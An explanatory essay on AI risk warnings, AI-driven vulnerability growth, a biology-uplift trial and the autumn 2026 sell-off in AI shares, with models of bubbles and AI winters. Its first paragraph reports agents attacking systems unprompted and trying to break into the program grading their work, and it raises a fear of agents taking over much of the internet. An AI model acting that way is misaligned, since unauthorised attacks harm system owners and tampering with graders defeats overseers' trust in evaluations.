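The clearest incident behind the warnings of 2026 involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A group of agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026 a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

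Warnings that AI would find security flaws on a large scale have already come true. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, which implies that the number they exploit has roughly doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400. These figures don't measure damage, which could have risen more or less than the count, but they suggest that attackers still can't exploit everything that AI finds.

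The evidence on biological weapons is more reassuring, but it is older. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, some with help from AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This counts against claims that the chatbots of mid-2025 could turn an untrained person into a competent laboratory worker.

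However, the trial could have missed a moderate effect. If, hypothetically, 10 per cent of people succeeded without AI and 20 per cent with it, a trial of this size with two equal groups would miss the difference more than half the time. Models have also improved a lot since mid-2025, so the trial can't show that those of late 2026 are harmless.

### Whether weariness makes people ignore warnings

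Many people think years of exaggerated promises have made the public less willing to listen when a company warns of danger. Research on tornado warnings makes this plausible. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. But people learn within an hour whether a tornado warning was right, whereas it may take years to learn whether a warning of AI catastrophe was right, and some of the harm may never be traced to its cause.

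Some people discount Anthropic's warnings, which Amodei writes have brought accusations of hype and "doomerism". Those people may not have been tired of hype, and they might not have believed him otherwise. Some may distrust any company that sells what it warns about, which is reasonable even if they have never heard of GPT-2.

Americans as a whole do not appear to have stopped listening to these warnings. In polls, about three-quarters worry that AI could threaten human survival, and about as many distrust the leaders of AI companies, so many people must take the danger seriously while distrusting the executives who warn of it. Pollsters have measured weariness and fear in separate surveys, and nobody knows whether the people most tired of hearing about AI are also the least worried by it.

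## The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 and the prospect of another winter

Investors' doubts about AI are easier to measure than the public's, because investors act on them by selling. On 6 October 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, which tracks nearly all the shares on the American exchange where most big technology companies are listed, reached a record. By 4 December it had fallen by about 12 per cent, and shares in companies that make AI chips or rent out computers for AI had fallen much further.

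### Two months of selling

The fall in AI shares started with company results in the last week of October, according to Lang and Uberti's *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the chip maker Intel each had their worst day on the stock market. The table shows the main falls up to early December and the events that reporters linked to them.

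| Date | What fell | What set it off |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October | Alphabet, by 13% | Search advertising grew more slowly, partly because people were using Google's AI mode |
| 30 October | Intel, by 29% | The company forecast weak sales of personal computers, because the AI boom had made memory chips expensive |
| 5 November | Nasdaq Composite, by 5.5% | Voters had backed opponents of data centres two days earlier |
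| 25 November | Nasdaq 100, briefly to 20% below its record close | New tariffs, the prospect of higher interest rates and doubts about returns on AI spending |
| 4 December | Nasdaq Composite, by 2.4% | Nvidia was reportedly about to file its accounts late, and OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing |

The drop on 5 November took the Nasdaq Composite to 24,315, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Reuters' *Nasdaq sinks about 4%* (2026) describes a fall on the morning of 25 November, which had mostly reversed by the close, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) gives the close on 4 December as 24,187, only half a per cent lower than a month earlier. Chip companies did worse than the market. The Philadelphia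 semiconductor index, which covers 30 of the largest, lost about a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026).

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, during this downturn. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), reports that the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, the largest such sale on record. The price rose 17 per cent that day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The sale covered only about 5 per cent of the company, so that valuation rests on trades in a small part of it.

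Other AI shares fell on the same day because investors worried that the boom might be over, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026). Anthropic's share price dropped below $83 within a week, as Terrats notes in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026) puts it at around $120 by 4 December, about 45 per cent above the offer price. Investors were evidently choosing between AI companies rather than abandoning them all.

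### Why investors sold

The elections made investors doubt how many data centres American companies would be able to build. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put around 30 per cent of the capacity expected in 2028 at risk (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026). Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that building in the United States was "going to be harder" (Oreskovic, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, 2026). Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology shares, moved his forecast for the peak in spending growth from 2028 or 2029 to 2027. He was forecasting slower growth rather than a collapse, and still thought the big technology companies would easily spend more than $1 trillion in 2027.

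Interest rates had also risen in late summer, which hurt the "neoclouds", smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that borrow heavily to build data centres and rent out the computers inside. Both had lost at least half their market value since 6 October, and the price of insuring against a CoreWeave default reached a record high. Investors were also asking when the spending would pay off, and Amazon had just reported a plunge in free cash flow, the money a company has left after its running costs and investments.

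In November, 169 fund managers, who together manage $461 billion, answered Bank of America's monthly survey. The share who said companies were investing too much exceeded the share who said too little by a record 38 percentage points, and 52 per cent expected at least one of the largest cloud companies to announce a cut in investment within six months (John, 2026, *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*).

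Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) adds that 34 per cent of the managers named an AI bubble as the main risk to the world economy, up from 23 per cent in October. The net proportion holding more technology shares than their benchmark fell from 37 to 12 per cent, the biggest monthly drop since 2006.

The managers answered between 6 and 12 November, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026). The survey began the day after the Nasdaq's biggest fall, so the answers must partly reflect it. Only 3 per cent of the managers expected a recession. A manager can also believe both that AI works very well and that companies are paying too much for it.

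### How falling prices could become a winter

A fall in AI shares leads to an AI winter only if research funding dries up too, and debt is the most likely link between the two. A hypothetical cloud company that has borrowed $10 billion at 8 per cent pays $800 million a year in interest. It earns $1 billion a year from its computers after running costs, which leaves a profit of $200 million. When the loans come due, nervous lenders ask for 12 per cent, and the interest rises to $1.2 billion. The company now loses $200 million a year with the same computers and customers, so it cancels its next data centre.

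When a chip maker loses an order, the AI developer that planned to rent the new computers has to pay more elsewhere or train a smaller model. If its next product then disappoints customers, its revenue grows more slowly and it raises less from investors. It will probably protect the products that earn money and cut research that won't pay for years. Graduates find fewer research jobs, and students choose other subjects. Slower progress makes the sceptics seem right, so the next round of funding is even harder to raise.

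This chain of events can stop at several points. A richer company may buy the half-built data centre. A glut of computers also makes them cheaper to rent, which helps researchers who did not borrow to build them. By early December 2026 only its first steps had occurred. Lenders were charging more to insure CoreWeave's debt, and Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some data centre projects run by Nebius and two other small companies, as Reuters reports.

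### Who paid then and who pays now

The ALPAC and Lighthill reports could do so much damage because a few government agencies paid for nearly all the work they reviewed. Companies paid for much of the 1980s boom, but the market was so small that cheaper workstations could ruin the makers of Lisp machines within a few years. AI funding now comes mainly from four sources.

| Source | Signs of strain in autumn 2026 | Signs of strength |
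|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies' profits | Amazon's free cash flow plunged | Most of them also earn money from advertising, shopping or ordinary cloud services |
| Stock markets | Chip shares lost a quarter of their value in two months | Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares during the fall |
| Lenders | Insurance on CoreWeave's debt reached a record price | The largest borrowers can repay from their other businesses |
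| Paying customers | OpenAI's revenue was flat for two months and nearly 20% below its target | OpenAI still earned at a rate of about $50 billion a year, and Anthropic's revenue was soaring |

Lending to the smaller cloud companies is the most exposed. Shareholders can wait for a fallen share price to recover, but a loan comes due on a fixed date, and these companies have no income from a search engine or online shop to repay it. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports, however, that 38 per cent of the fund managers surveyed thought a credit crisis was most likely to begin in the bonds of the largest cloud companies, while 30 per cent named private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. They may have been thinking of the size of the damage, since the largest companies borrow far more. But CoreWeave's difficulties had already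 begun, while the largest companies were still profitable.

Customers matter most in the long run, because the other three sources all depend on expected future sales. Companies have kept raising their AI budgets despite disappointing returns, and Amy Webb told Lichtenberg that AI makes production cheap but makes "everything else in companies much more expensive". If customers come to agree with her, cheap loans will not sustain the developers for long.

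No single committee could now cut off AI's funding, but the funding can disappear faster. ALPAC took more than two years to report, whereas the chip companies lost a quarter of their value in two months. Researchers have moved from universities to companies, as Senator notes, so a company that cuts its spending may cut research directly.

### Minsky's stages and Senator's three endings

The economist Hyman Minsky studied how financial booms turn into crises, and Senator applies a five-stage version of his account to AI. In the first stage, displacement, something new changes what people expect to earn, as ChatGPT did in 2022. A boom follows as more investors buy, and then euphoria, when many buy because prices are rising. Cautious investors sell in the profit-taking stage, and in the panic everyone tries to sell at once. Minsky also argued that long good times encourage people to take on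 debts they can repay only by borrowing again, so a small shock can end a boom.

Bank of America's strategists concluded in November that the boom and euphoria had ended but that investors were not yet frightened enough to make shares a bargain. That places AI in the profit-taking stage. However, a pause during a boom looks the same, and the sell-off of August 2024 turned out to be such a pause.

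Senator's own model has three possible endings. In disillusionment, expectations prove unrealistic, so research money disappears, companies close their pilot projects and researchers avoid the term "AI". He thinks expert systems ended this way. In realism, the bubble deflates slowly while people learn what the technology is good for. In "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations and changes the world, as the internet did.

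A market crash is compatible with all three endings. Even the internet, Senator's example of an explosion, changed the world after investors had lost enormous sums. The fall of autumn 2026 therefore doesn't show which ending is coming. The ending may also differ between parts of AI. In mathematics, models have already exceeded the expectations of leading experts, while company projects look more like realism, with modest savings and a lot of trial and error.

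Senator expects and hopes for realism, but he also describes how a winter could come without disappointment in AI. Rival companies could rush out systems without understanding the risks and cause a disaster, after which governments would impose broad restrictions and funding would dry up. The investors who sold on 5 November feared a mild version of this, in which political opposition slows the industry even though its products work.

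### A model in which booms and busts grow

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, built a mathematical model of several related technologies that grow or shrink together. For each technology *i*, it tracks supply *x*, demand *y*, investment *z* and the size of the market *u*, which is the most demand the market can hold. A dot over a letter means its rate of change:

$$\begin{aligned}
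s_i &= \alpha x_i y_i \\
\dot{x}_i &= b z_i - d x_i \\
\dot{y}_i &= r y_i (1 - y_i/u_i) - s_i \\
\dot{z}_i &= s_i - c z_i \\
\dot{u}_i &= \sigma \max\Big(0, \sum_{k}(y_k - y_i)\Big)
\end{aligned}$$

Investment adds to supply, and old supply wears out. Demand grows towards the size of the market and shrinks as supply satisfies it. Sales (*s*) attract new investment, which otherwise fades. In the last line, *k* runs over the related technologies. When demand for them is higher than demand for technology *i*, the market for *i* expands and never shrinks again.

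In Roman and Bertolotti's model, a boom starts when demand exceeds supply. Sales bring in investment, but supply takes time to build and keeps growing after it catches up with demand. Sales then drop, investment dries up and supply shrinks until demand recovers. For a single technology, the outcome depends on *α*, the rate at which sales attract investment. With a market size of 100 and the other values they chose, supply dies out if *α* is below 0.001, the system settles after a few swings if *α* is between 0.001 and about 0.005, and booms and busts repeat forever if it is higher.

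By their formula, both thresholds are inversely proportional to the size of the market, so a market five times as large would begin to cycle at an *α* of about 0.001. This helps explain what happens when technologies expand one another's markets. With *α* at 0.001, the linked system settled down when *σ*, the rate at which growth spreads between technologies, was 0.001, but went through irregular booms and busts when *σ* was 0.005. Each boom and bust was generally bigger than the last because the markets had grown, and demand eventually collapsed to zero.

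Roman and Bertolotti conclude that a new AI winter is plausible but "not inevitable". Their model supports little beyond that cautious conclusion. They chose its numbers to illustrate behaviour and did not fit them to AI. The main version has ten identical technologies, each linked to about five others, and no lenders, share prices or governments. Larger booms are much easier to produce when the market can never shrink.

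Their closest real-world match is the trade in NFTs, digital certificates of ownership that people bought and sold as collectibles. That market boomed and collapsed, but many buyers wanted NFTs only to resell them, whereas people use AI for work. Two runs of the model that began with almost the same demand also soon diverged, so the model couldn't predict the date of a crash even if its numbers were right.

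Their policy advice partly conflicts with their results. They recommend open standards and shared knowledge to spread innovation, although faster spreading is one of the two things that destabilise the model. They answer that the shape of the network matters too, because booms begin at lower values of *α* and *σ* when a few technologies have most of the links, so links should be spread evenly. Nvidia looks like such a hub. On 4 December, a report that it would file its accounts late pushed the American market down sharply, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026), although weak employment figures also worried investors.

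### Railways and the dot-com crash

Many people expect AI to follow the pattern of the railways and the internet, in which investors lost money but the technology lasted. British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, while the network grew from roughly 2,000 miles to 6,000. The Nasdaq fell by 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015, by which time most Americans owned smartphones.

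Stringham (2026), who advises companies on AI, compares asking whether AI is overvalued with asking the same about the internet in 1996, when parts of it were too expensive and others too cheap (*Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*). His choice of year is hopeful. When the Nasdaq reached its low in 2002, someone who had bought the index in 1996 and held on had roughly broken even, while someone who had bought in March 2000 had lost more than three-quarters of their money. The internet was equally important in both cases. Nobody knows whether December 2026 is more like 1996, 2000 or 2001.

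The comparison is also biased, because people choose railways and the internet as examples knowing that they succeeded. Most technologies that fall into Gartner's trough never come back, if The Economist's estimate is right. AI is unlikely to be one of them, since hundreds of millions of people already use it.

A crash would also leave less behind than the railway and telecoms crashes did. Railway track lasts for decades, and the optical fibre that telephone companies buried in the 1990s carried traffic long after many of the companies had gone bankrupt. But AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear. The buildings, power connections and methods for training models would last longer, and researchers could keep improving the methods with less money.

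### Share prices as evidence about AI's abilities

A share price is an estimate of a company's future profits, which depend on interest rates, competitors and laws as well as on what its products can do. Shares in Alphabet and Intel both fell partly because AI was popular. People were asking Google's AI questions instead of using ordinary search, and AI data centres were buying the memory that computer makers needed. In September, the Nasdaq slipped by 147 points, about half a per cent, after the heads of AI companies, who thought progress was too fast, called for slower development, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026).

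Share prices and the models' abilities also moved in different directions that autumn. Between 5 November and 4 December, while the Nasdaq fell slightly, Claude models helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and settled the invariant subspace problem. These results do not show that AI companies will make money, just as a rise in share prices would not have shown that the models were improving.

Sales figures are more direct evidence about the products than share prices are. OpenAI's revenue stalled after customers responded coolly to GPT-6.2, which suggests that many did not think it was worth paying more for. But they may have preferred a competitor's model, since Anthropic's revenue was growing quickly.

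Researchers can establish the technical limits of AI methods without looking at markets. In *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026) argue that the methods in fashion before earlier winters faced real mathematical barriers. A method may be unable to represent the right answer, need too much computing to find it, or need too much data to learn it. They use the term "winter regime" for cases where at least two of these barriers apply at once, though they do not claim that the barriers alone caused the winters.

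Their simplest example is the perceptron, an early neural network. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and outputs yes if the total is above zero. Suppose it should output yes only when one of two inputs is 1 and the other is 0. With both inputs at 0 it must output no, so *b* is negative. With one input at 1 it must output yes, so *w*₁ + *b* and *w*₂ + *b* are both positive, and so is their sum, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b*. Because *b* is negative, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* is larger still, so the perceptron also outputs yes when both inputs are 1, which is wrong. No choice of weights can fix this, but adding more layers did.

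No discovery of this kind about LLMs set off the selling in 2026. A market fall can still limit the abilities of future models if developers respond by spending less on research and training. Outsiders should be able to see such cuts, since Anthropic has listed its shares and must now report its research spending every quarter.
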